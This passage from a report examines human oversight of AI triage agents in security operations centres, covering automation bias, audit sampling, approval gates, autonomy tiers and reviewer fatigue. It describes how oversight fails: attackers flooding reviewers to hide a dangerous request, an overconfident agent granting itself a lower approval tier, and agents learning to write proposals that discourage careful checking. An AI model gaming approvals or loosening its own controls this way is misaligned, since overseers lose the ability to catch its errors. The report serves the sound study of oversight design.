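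The setting also limits the findings. Analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, managers let only experienced staff take part, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. Those three estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the study had no measurements of how long manual work took. Near the end, one of them told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the agent). Analysts' habits may change with use beyond the first four months.

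### How often people correct a wrong machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes. In a review of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it can lead to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of the backup server. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, for example by overlooking a real theft because the agent called it a backup.

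The best evidence from security work is still Bono's phishing trial, which found a large effect for omission but no significant one for commission.

Results from other fields vary with the people and the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with a threshold of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they crossed the threshold to side with the AI. They corrected their own mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the chance of following a wrong suggestion must have been higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

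Training may help people reject an AI's wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy identification tasks, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed user studies and found that automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online workers with little stake in the answer.

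Expertise does not remove the problem, though, since Bono's participants were professionals. They also knew how accurate the agent usually was, so some of their agreement was sensible. Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable trust in a single case, but it becomes visible when people keep agreeing with the agent despite evidence in front of them that it is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Reviewers will probably use an override less often if it requires four screens and a written form than if it takes one click, however accurate the agent is.

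One way to reduce over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. In a SOC, the interface could show the evidence first and reveal the agent's verdict only after the analyst has recorded their own. This loses much of the time the agent saves, so it suits alerts from critical systems and a sample of other alerts better than the whole queue.

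Practitioners worry about the same problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output.

The participants blamed people and working conditions more than the technology. They mentioned lack of expertise, growing familiarity, a drift towards accepting everything, time pressure, fatigue, persuasive wording and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, someone skips a review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody has agreed to hand over.

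The same manager had also seen a model repeatedly flag nightly backups as data theft because it lacked information about the company's routine. The hypothetical backup example therefore describes a failure that has occurred in practice.

These interviews record opinions, not measured error rates. The interviewers' prepared list of five risks included over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent, and most participants came from Western Europe. Participants disagreed about remedies. Many wanted the model to show its reasoning and sources, but one engineer pointed out a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer.

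### Why a wrongly closed alert is harder to catch

People tend to notice false alarms. If the agent mistakes a backup for data theft, an analyst sees the alert or an administrator notices that the server has gone offline. But if the agent dismisses a real theft as a backup and closes the alert, nothing may prompt anyone to review it. Thurner and colleagues found that most practitioners therefore wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person.

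Overall accuracy hides this difference because attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, an agent that closed every alert as benign would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. But an agent that wrongly escalated just 1% of harmless alerts would give analysts about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Ndichu and colleagues warn that tired analysts respond with blanket suppression rules, which create blind spots that attackers can use.

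Agents do not necessarily take extra care before closing an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity to test five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. Each agent had to dismiss or escalate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

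The agents made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, but in four of the five approaches the searches before a dismissal returned fewer records. The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When searches for surrounding activity found nothing, agents in four approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour, or that an intruder had deleted the records.

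Having the agent review its own answers lowered its accuracy. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 correct ones, while another corrected 25 and overturned 132. In these reviews, the agent mostly reinterpreted the same evidence instead of collecting more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It also sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

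The size of this improvement may not carry over to a real SOC. In the test sample, two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts without a false alarm. Real attacks are rarely so easy to separate from harmless activity. The weaker agents' failures are more informative, because they missed many attacks even in this easy sample.

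### Checking the alerts that nobody sees

A SOC can have people review a sample of closed alerts to look for any that were closed wrongly. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, reports that analysts at the security company Intezer review a random 5% of the alerts its system processes. A sample of this size finds few rare errors.

Suppose the agent closes 10,000 alerts as benign and 10 of them are real attacks. A random 5% review covers 500 closures and contains 0.5 of the wrong ones on average. Let f be the share reviewed, k the number of wrong closures and d the chance that a reviewer recognises a wrong closure on seeing it. The chance of finding at least one is approximately:

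P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

With perfect reviewers (d = 1), this gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. So the review finds nothing in six out of ten batches, although every batch contains ten missed attacks. The SOC would have to review about 2,600 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 83% of the missed attacks, as unaided analysts did in Bono's trial, P falls to 35%. At 54%, the rate for analysts who could see the agent's verdict, it falls to 24%. These rates come from phishing emails and may differ for other alerts, but they are a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers. *SIR-Bench* (2026) cites operational data that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks under time pressure. The agent it tested missed 14 of 475 attacks, although the analysts' figure comes from different cases. A reviewer who disagrees with the agent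 may therefore be wrong, so a disputed case needs further evidence.

A review that finds no errors can also leave many missed attacks undetected. If 1% of all closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If reviewers check 300 closures and find no errors, the SOC can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but 1% of 10,000 closures is 100 missed attacks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 closures and finding no errors.

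Some companies borrow their sample sizes from factory inspection. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes reviewing 20 of about 500 daily alerts. A sample that size can reveal a frequent problem, such as analysts writing poor notes. But if five of the 500 alerts were attacks closed by mistake, the sample would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Factory sampling tests whether a batch is good enough overall, while in security one missed attack can matter more than all the other alerts in the batch.

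The alternative is to review risky closures more often. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, describes a scheme that does this at the Swiss company InfoGuard. Each week, software selects cases at random, but it includes a larger share of the critical ones. The scheme separates errors that can cause harm, such as missing a serious incident, from poor explanations and procedural slips, so that good paperwork cannot offset a missed attack. Under its rules, reviewers check more cases when quality falls and fewer when it stays high. Bortoluzzi doesn't report how many errors the scheme has found.

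The gain can be large if the SOC knows where the risk lies. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 closures involve critical systems, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. If the SOC reviews 400 of those closures and 100 of the other 9,000, reviewers who catch every error they see have a 98% chance of finding at least one, compared with 40% for a purely random sample of 500. But if all 10 errors are among the routine closures, the chance drops to 11%. A SOC should therefore keep some random reviews in every group, particularly because an attacker may aim for the alerts that seem least important.

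Error rates from weighted samples need to be adjusted for how often reviewers check each group. In this example, reviewers see 40% of the critical closures but only 1 in 90 of the routine ones, so each error they find represents 2.5 errors among critical closures and 90 among routine ones. Adding up the raw findings would badly understate the errors in routine work.

### Who may override whom, and with what reason

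An analyst's override must take precedence over the agent's verdict; otherwise it is only advisory. If the agent finds new evidence after the analyst has marked the backup as benign, it can reopen the question and show the evidence, but it should not restore its own verdict. The software should keep both verdicts and record who made each one and when. Microsoft's *manage alerts* describes an alert history that records each change and comment.

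Disagreements among people are less straightforward. At some of the SOCs in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, experienced staff check a model's output, and one analyst described a rule that two people must agree before a new response procedure goes into use. A SOC could ask for a second reviewer whenever someone lowers a verdict, because a mistaken downgrade can hide an attack. But 34 of the 36 changes in the university study lowered the verdict, so the rule would slow nearly every override, including those that fix obvious false alarms. The rule makes more sense for critical systems and for exceptions that will apply to future cases.

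The organisation also has to decide in advance who is responsible for mistakes. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor answers for a model's mistake. An analyst who expects to be blamed for every wrong override, but not for accepting an agent's wrong verdict, has good reason not to override.

Requiring a reason for an override has similar side effects. A reason helps the next analyst and makes a bad override easier to spot, but if the form accepts any text, the reason can be empty. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives the example of a report that closed an alert as a false positive with phrases such as "this poses no issue" and no account of the actual system. A change-ticket number would be far more useful for the backup because someone else can look it up. But a compulsory form makes disagreeing more work than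 agreeing, and people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort. The SOC can reduce this imbalance by limiting the form to one checkable fact and asking for the same fact when an analyst accepts a verdict on a critical system.

The reason recorded for an override should also include any doubt about the verdict. In 26 of the tickets in the university study, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They may well have been right, but a later reader would not know that the case had ever been in doubt. A reason such as "Benign because students often run tunnels; owner not contacted" would show how much checking was behind the verdict.

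### What an override rate can show

Managers may want to judge the agent by how often analysts override it. A low rate can mean that the agent is good or that the analysts are not paying attention. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the share of its errors that analysts catch, and r the share of its correct verdicts that they wrongly change. The override rate is then:

o = e × d + (1 − e) × r

For simplicity, this example assumes that analysts never change a correct verdict, so r = 0. In one SOC, the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and analysts catch 90% of the errors. In another, it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch 18%. Managers of both SOCs see an override rate of 1.8%, even though 0.2% of all verdicts remain wrong in the first and 8.2% in the second.

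Analysts in the university study changed 33% of verdicts overall, but the rate varied widely by verdict type: 70% for uncertain verdicts, 27% for malicious ones and zero for benign ones. The high rate for uncertain verdicts mostly reflects local knowledge that the agent lacked. The agent may have been right about all 38 benign verdicts, but even if analysts had checked each one thoroughly, its true error rate for such verdicts could still be nearly 8%.

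Seeded test cases can distinguish a good agent from an inattentive analyst. The SOC adds cases with known answers to the queue, gives some of them a wrong verdict, and counts how many of those the analysts correct. This measures d directly, and the cases with a correct verdict measure r.

Bono's trial shows how to make a convincing seed. To make it look as if the agent had missed an attack, he took a real malicious email, changed the verdict to benign and attached the explanation from a harmless email of the same type. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also made sure that no detail in the explanation openly contradicted the email, because an obvious mismatch would test proofreading more than investigation.

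A SOC could seed a theft in the same way, by attaching the agent's explanation for a routine backup to a past case of stolen data. If analysts catch 18 of 20 such seeds, d is about 90%, and a 1.8% override rate suggests that the agent is wrong in roughly 2% of cases. If they catch 4 of 20, the same override rate suggests an error rate of around 9%. Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate, since catching 18 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 68% to 99%.

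The estimate also assumes that analysts treat seeds like ordinary alerts. Bono planted two errors in every 25 emails, a much higher rate than a SOC normally sees, and frequent errors may keep people more alert than rare ones. A live programme would need to spread its seeds thinly over months and vary them enough that analysts cannot recognise them. Staff should know that the programme exists, but not which cases belong to it. Managers will get more honest results if they use the scores to improve the process rather than to punish individuals.

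Seeded cases also need technical safeguards. The software has to block any real containment action that a seeded verdict would trigger, and an analyst who starts an urgent response must learn immediately that the case is a test. The software also has to keep seeded cases out of case memory. Otherwise, a theft that the SOC deliberately labelled as a backup could become a precedent for judging the next real theft.

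## Approval: which decisions should wait for a person

An analyst who overrides a verdict at 02:05 may be too late if the agent isolated the server at 02:04. An approval gate prevents this by holding a containment action until a person has decided on it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such gates as points where a run pauses for permission, clarification or other human input. Every pause takes time and attention, so a SOC has to choose which actions should wait for approval.

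### How a gate works

In the backup case, the gate would work in five steps:

1. The agent proposes isolating the new server and attaches its verdict, confidence and evidence.
2. The software saves the state of the run and holds the action.
3. The analyst sees the proposal, the context needed to judge it, and a list of what the agent could not check.
4. The analyst approves, rejects or changes the action. The software records who decided, when, and what was on the screen.
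5. The run resumes with the analyst's decision, or ends.

The pause only works if the agent has no other way to isolate the server, such as its own password for the network equipment. The software also has to keep track of what it is waiting for. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for SOCs in finance that stores pending approvals, deadlines and cancellations in the run's state, so that a run can resume after an interruption. Approvals should also expire, because the situation may have changed if the analyst agrees to isolation at 02:10 and the software carries it out at 04:00.

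There are two common alternatives to a gate. With a veto window, the software announces the action and carries it out after a set time unless someone cancels it. With later review, the agent acts at once and a person examines the action afterwards. The differences matter most when nobody answers. Suppose the agent proposes isolation at 02:04:

| Arrangement | Nobody answers, and the upload is a backup | Nobody answers, and the upload is a theft |
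|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The backup finishes | The theft continues |
| Ten-minute veto window | The server goes offline at 02:14 | The thief gets ten more minutes |
| Later review | The server goes offline at 02:04 | The theft stops at 02:04 |

A ten-minute veto window makes sense only if someone is likely to look within that time. Otherwise, it gives a thief ten more minutes and still takes the server offline during a backup. An approval gate can send an unanswered request to a second analyst, or take a default action after a deadline. The best default depends on which mistake would do more harm.

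### When acting costs less than waiting

Suppose the agent has called an activity malicious and can either isolate the machine now or ask an analyst first. Four quantities matter:

- p, the probability of a real attack
- F, the cost of isolating a machine that is not under attack
- D, the extra damage an attack does during the wait
- c, the cost of the analyst's time

If the agent acts now, it makes a mistake only when there is no attack, which has probability 1 − p. If it waits, the analyst's time costs c either way, and with probability p an attack does extra damage D. Assume for now that the analyst is always right, so waiting never leads to a wrongful isolation. The average costs are then:

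cost of acting now = (1 − p)F

cost of waiting = pD + c

Here is an example with invented costs, where p = 0.9, D = 5 and c = 1:

| Machine | F | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 20 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Production server | 200 | 20 | 5.5 |

With the same confidence in both cases, the agent should isolate the laptop at once but ask about the server. Setting the two costs equal gives the probability above which acting is cheaper:

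p* = (F − c) / (F + D)

This is 76% for the laptop and 97% for the server.

The agent shouldn't ask about everything below these thresholds, because it can also close an alert without asking. If an uncontained attack causes a loss of L = 1,000, closing the alert has an expected loss of pL. Asking has a lower expected loss only when p is above c / (L − D), or about 0.1%. If only 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, as in the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, most alerts would not justify a question unless further evidence raised p.

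Real analysts make mistakes. Let m be the chance that they reject a justified isolation, and a the chance that they approve a wrongful one. The cost of waiting becomes:

p[(1 − m)D + mL] + (1 − p)aF + c

In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 12% of its correct malicious verdicts and accepted 54% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the expected loss for the server is about 124 if the agent waits for approval, compared with 20 if it acts at once. Even if analysts never approved a wrongful isolation, waiting would have the lower expected loss only if they rejected fewer than about 1.6% of justified isolations.

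This probably overstates the problem, because an analyst who rejects an isolation can keep watching the server and reconsider. But it does suggest that approval gates help most when the analyst can find out something the agent can't, such as whether a change ticket exists. If the analyst only rereads the agent's evidence, the gate adds delay and another chance for error.

The rule also depends on a reliable estimate of p. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the cases it reports with 90% confidence turn out to be attacks. Suppose it reports 98% for the server when the true figure is 90%. The expected loss then appears to be 4 from acting and 5.9 from waiting, so the agent isolates the server. The true expected losses are 20 from acting and 5.5 from waiting. In the backup case, the agent's confidence could rise each night as it finds more of its own mistaken entries in case memory.

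When p is uncertain, the agent can look for more evidence before it acts or asks. Kojukhov and Bovshover (2026), in *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity*, propose a system in which several agents assess a case. Another component then chooses whether to act, escalate, defer or collect more evidence, based partly on how uncertain the agents are and how much they disagree. The system was more accurate and better calibrated than simpler ones on benchmark data, but Kojukhov and Bovshover did not test it in a working SOC. Disagreement would be little help with the backup if all the agents searched the same case memory, because they would probably make the same mistake.

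A milder containment action can make the choice easier by lowering F. Instead of isolating the server, the agent could block its connection to the storage provider for fifteen minutes. If F is 15 for this block, the expected loss from acting at once is 1.5. A thief could switch to another destination, so the block may not prevent all the damage, but it gives the analyst time to decide about isolation. F should still include any loss that reversing the action can't undo, such as a missed nightly backup.

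### Do more approvals make the system safer?

It seems natural to assume that they do. The argument has four premises:

1. Some of the actions an agent proposes are dangerous.
2. Reviewers can tell which ones are dangerous.
3. Reviewers judge each request equally well, however many they have already seen.
4. Waiting for an answer does no harm.

If all of these assumptions were true, an extra approval request could only help, because it would give someone another chance to catch a dangerous action. Some actions are dangerous, but waiting can also do harm. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) challenges the assumptions about reviewers.

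Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many difficult ones, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three simulated reviewers then labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe.

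All three reviewers were language-model personas, so the 0.52 measures how differently models label actions when told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Human analysts might agree more than the models did, or less. But the personas disagreed mainly about how much risk to accept, and analysts could have the same disagreement about a server. A SOC can reduce it by deciding in advance how much harm wrongly isolating each important machine would do.

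To examine fatigue, Turan used a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after n earlier requests:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, then gets worse by two percentage points with each request beyond the 25th. After 65 requests, the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions. Turan varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer and calculated how many dangerous ones got through:

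| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, because routine requests tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The formula also leaves out breaks and shift changes, which would let a reviewer recover.

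By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous, so a high escalation rate makes sense for that set, but the range of 64% to 72% is not a target for a SOC. Where attacks are as rare as one alert in 10,000, the best rate is likely to be much lower. Each unnecessary request may make the next review a little worse, and attackers can exploit this by flooding reviewers with harmless requests to hide a dangerous one.

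### What people do with approval requests

The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.)

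The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or just under 90%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the idea that reviewers get worse with repetition, but unlike Turan's imaginary reviewer, who starts out perfect, the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when fresh. Fewer requests would therefore solve only part of the problem.

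Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify turning the classifier on by default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and an analyst responsible for a company's production server would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they engage more when they can see what the agent is trying to achieve, although plans also give people more to disagree with. For the backup server, a request that reads "isolate this server, which will stop any backup now running" gives the analyst more to think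 about than a bare network command.

People may also turn off approval prompts that appear too often. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or turned off prompts for shell commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

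That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate is a weak measure of safety. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An agent that does not stop for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt. Watching works better for code, where people can often undo a mistake, than for an isolation command that takes effect immediately.

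### Choosing which cases to send to analysts

If analysts can review only a few requests carefully, the agent should send the ones where their judgement helps most. One approach is to rank proposed actions by the loss from acting minus the loss from waiting. With the earlier figures and an analyst who is always right, the difference is 14.5 for the server, 4.25 for a second server with p = 0.95, and −3.5 for the laptop. If there is time for only one review, it should go to the first server, which the agent is less sure about than the second.

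A more advanced version of this problem is learning to defer, in which a model learns from past cases when to hand a decision to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies it to fraud alerts. One model flags suspicious cases, and another decides which of them people should handle, based on the cost of each kind of error and the reviewers' limited capacity. The paper varies the workload by setting the first model to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate cases. Turan notes that the method assumes each reviewer's error rate stays the same, while a later method, FALCON, also models fatigue.

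These methods require knowing who was right in past cases, which is easier with fraud than with intrusions. A bank can often establish later whether a payment was fraudulent. If a SOC mistakes data theft for a backup and closes the alert, it may never discover the error, and a model trained on its records would learn to treat similar thefts as harmless.

Evidence from working SOCs is limited. Ndichu and colleagues' survey includes a 2025 preprint on learning to defer from analysts' feedback, but they found evidence from real operations in only a small share of their 87 core studies. For now, a SOC can use simple cost estimates and check them against reviewed cases.

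### How long an attacker will wait

So far, D has been fixed, but damage usually grows with time. Suppose it grows by 0.5 per minute, so a ten-minute wait gives the earlier figure of 5. With p = 0.9 and an analyst who is always right, asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to come within about 42 minutes for the server, or about two minutes for the laptop.

Real damage grows less evenly than this, because an intruder can do much more after reaching a second machine or starting to copy data. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. The company's later *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five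 minutes.

CrowdStrike sells rapid detection and response, and its fastest cases are not typical. But even 29 minutes is short once requests queue up. The fastest average review time in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study was six and a half minutes. At that rate, an analyst with five earlier requests would need over half an hour to reach the next one. The intruder also has a head start, because the attack begins before the alert.

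A SOC can shorten the wait for approval by asking the reviewer a narrower question, such as whether a change ticket exists. Checking for a ticket takes a minute or two, while reviewing the whole investigation may take much longer. Even the ticket check may be too slow for attacks that unfold in under five minutes, so the agent needs advance permission to take a limited, reversible step against them.

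### Tiers of autonomy

Rather than decide this afresh for every alert, a SOC can sort actions into tiers by how much harm they could do and how easily people can reverse them. Fatouros and colleagues propose three:

| Tier | Typical actions | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible look-ups, triage and summaries | No approval |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment and actions that depend on the agent's confidence | An analyst's countersignature |
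| 3 | High-severity or hard-to-reverse actions, actions that affect customers, and containment with side effects | Explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded reason |

In the paper's worked example, the agent suspects that an email requesting a €184,000 transfer is from someone impersonating a client. The agent reports medium severity and 0.71 confidence, so the case falls in Tier 2 and waits for an analyst.

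Isolating a laptop would probably belong in Tier 2 and isolating the backup server in Tier 3. This is more cautious than the cost rule, which lets the agent isolate the laptop without asking if p is 0.9. The extra caution may be justified because financial regulators expect a record of important decisions, but someone would have to be awake to countersign at 02:04. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested their design in practice.

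Their main agent also assigns the tier, partly based on its own confidence. An overconfident agent could therefore give itself too much freedom. It would be safer for the SOC to set a minimum tier for each action and machine, using software the model cannot change. The agent could then raise the tier when its confidence is low, but never lower it.

Agents may need to be barred from some actions entirely. Anthropic designed the Claude Code classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. The user has to run such a command personally or leave automatic mode. The software also returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

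If only irreversible actions required approval, people might rarely be interrupted. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, but it used its own model to classify them, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering. Reversibility is also too narrow a test for a SOC, because isolating a production server for an hour can be very expensive even if it is reversible.

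A better model does not automatically justify more autonomy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A SOC that upgrades its agent can keep the old tiers until the new model has shown good judgement and calibration on the SOC's own cases.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

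Tiers leave analysts with the rarest and hardest decisions, which they may gradually become less able to make. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, drawing on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People maintain their skill and awareness of a system by working with it. As an agent takes over the routine work, they get less practice but still have to step in when something unusual happens.

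Training could make this worse if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, because quick approvals from tired reviewers would count as successes too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed proposals that discourage careful checking.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skill over the long term, but it is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in several fields, developers' accounts, and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so it points to falling attention and cannot show whether people lose skill over months. One analyst in the university SOC had stopped working tickets without the agent, but nobody measured whether that analyst's unaided work had worsened.

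One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent carries out a plan that the person has to follow and authorise as it unfolds. This makes oversight harder, but it does not show that people can't adapt. Experienced users who interrupt agents more often may already be adapting.

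Mitchell and colleagues partly accept that better explanations and logs might also solve the problem, but they argue that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no interface can make up for sessions that are too long. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate, which is consistent with this argument.

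Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned agents would make human oversight unnecessary, and that training on human preferences depends on ratings from people whose judgement may have declined. Even an agent trying to do exactly what the SOC wants could still isolate the server in the backup case, because it doesn't know that the job has moved.

In Anthropic's results, a classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 14%, so a SOC could reasonably replace many human approvals with automatic checks. But the danger in those commands was clear from their text, whereas the backup case depends on knowledge that neither the agent nor a classifier has. Automatic checks can handle obviously destructive actions and leave analysts more time for cases like the backup.

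Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouping related actions into one review, rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, and having them regularly practise without AI. For example, if an agent proposes isolating six machines because of one suspected intrusion, the analyst could review the whole plan once instead of answering six prompts. Each analyst could also investigate a few alerts per shift without seeing the agent's work.

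This practice takes time, but it would give the SOC data on fatigue and loss of skill. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality during a shift as ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy after t hours. If some of the unaided alerts have known answers, the SOC can measure this decline and use it to decide how many approval requests to send each person. It could also compare analysts' accuracy at the start of their shifts over several months to see whether their underlying skill is declining.

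## Memory correction: making the agent use what the analyst knows

Suppose the backup server's false alarm has come back eight nights in a row. Each night an analyst finds the change ticket, overrides the verdict and keeps the server online, but the agent has already stored the case as a theft. On the ninth morning the analyst adds an entry to case memory: "The nightly backup moved to this server on Tuesday. Its 02:00 upload is expected."

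A memory correction, unlike an override, is meant to change how the agent judges later cases. A SOC can also change the agent's future behaviour by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every run), tuning the detection rule that raises the alert, or retraining the model on new examples.

| Change | What it affects | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
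| Override | One case | At once | Change the verdict back |
| Memory correction | Later cases in which the agent retrieves the entry | At the next search after indexing | Remove or edit the entry, then review the verdicts it influenced |
| System prompt | Every later run | At the next run | Restore the old text |
| Detection rule | Every alert the rule would raise | Once the new rule is live | Restore the rule, though nobody has examined the alerts it suppressed |
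| Retraining | Potentially every case, including unrelated ones | After training and testing | Return to the earlier model, which also loses everything else it learned |

The system prompt suits rules that always apply, such as "never isolate a payment server without approval". It is a poor place for hundreds of facts about individual servers, because the model has to process all of them in every run. Tuning the detection rule would stop the nightly alarm, but it would also bypass the agent. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, doesn't examine alerts that a tuning rule has already resolved, so a real theft that matched the rule would go uninvestigated.

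Ai (2026) points out in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* that retraining for each correction is rarely feasible. So what an agent learns after deployment often depends on what its software stores.

### From a saved correction to a changed verdict

In the earlier notation, let c be the correction and W the wrong entries that the analyst removes. The next alert x′ then meets a different memory:

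M′ = (M \ W) ∪ {c}

v′ = f(x′, R(x′, M′))

Saving c changes M′, but the verdict v′ can change only if the search returns c and the model gives it enough weight. A correction has to get through five steps, and each can fail:

| Step | How it could fail in the backup case |
|---|---|
| Writing | The software saves the analyst's note in the alert's log but not in case memory, or a model shortens "this server's backup" to "backups" |
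| Indexing | The software files the entry under "new backup server", while alerts use the machine's network name |
| Retrieval | Old theft cases resemble the alert more closely, so the search leaves the correction out |
| Weighing | The model reads the correction next to several thefts and sides with the thefts |
| Changing the verdict | The model accepts that the backup has moved but doesn't conclude that the upload is harmless |

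If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the correction changes the verdict only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

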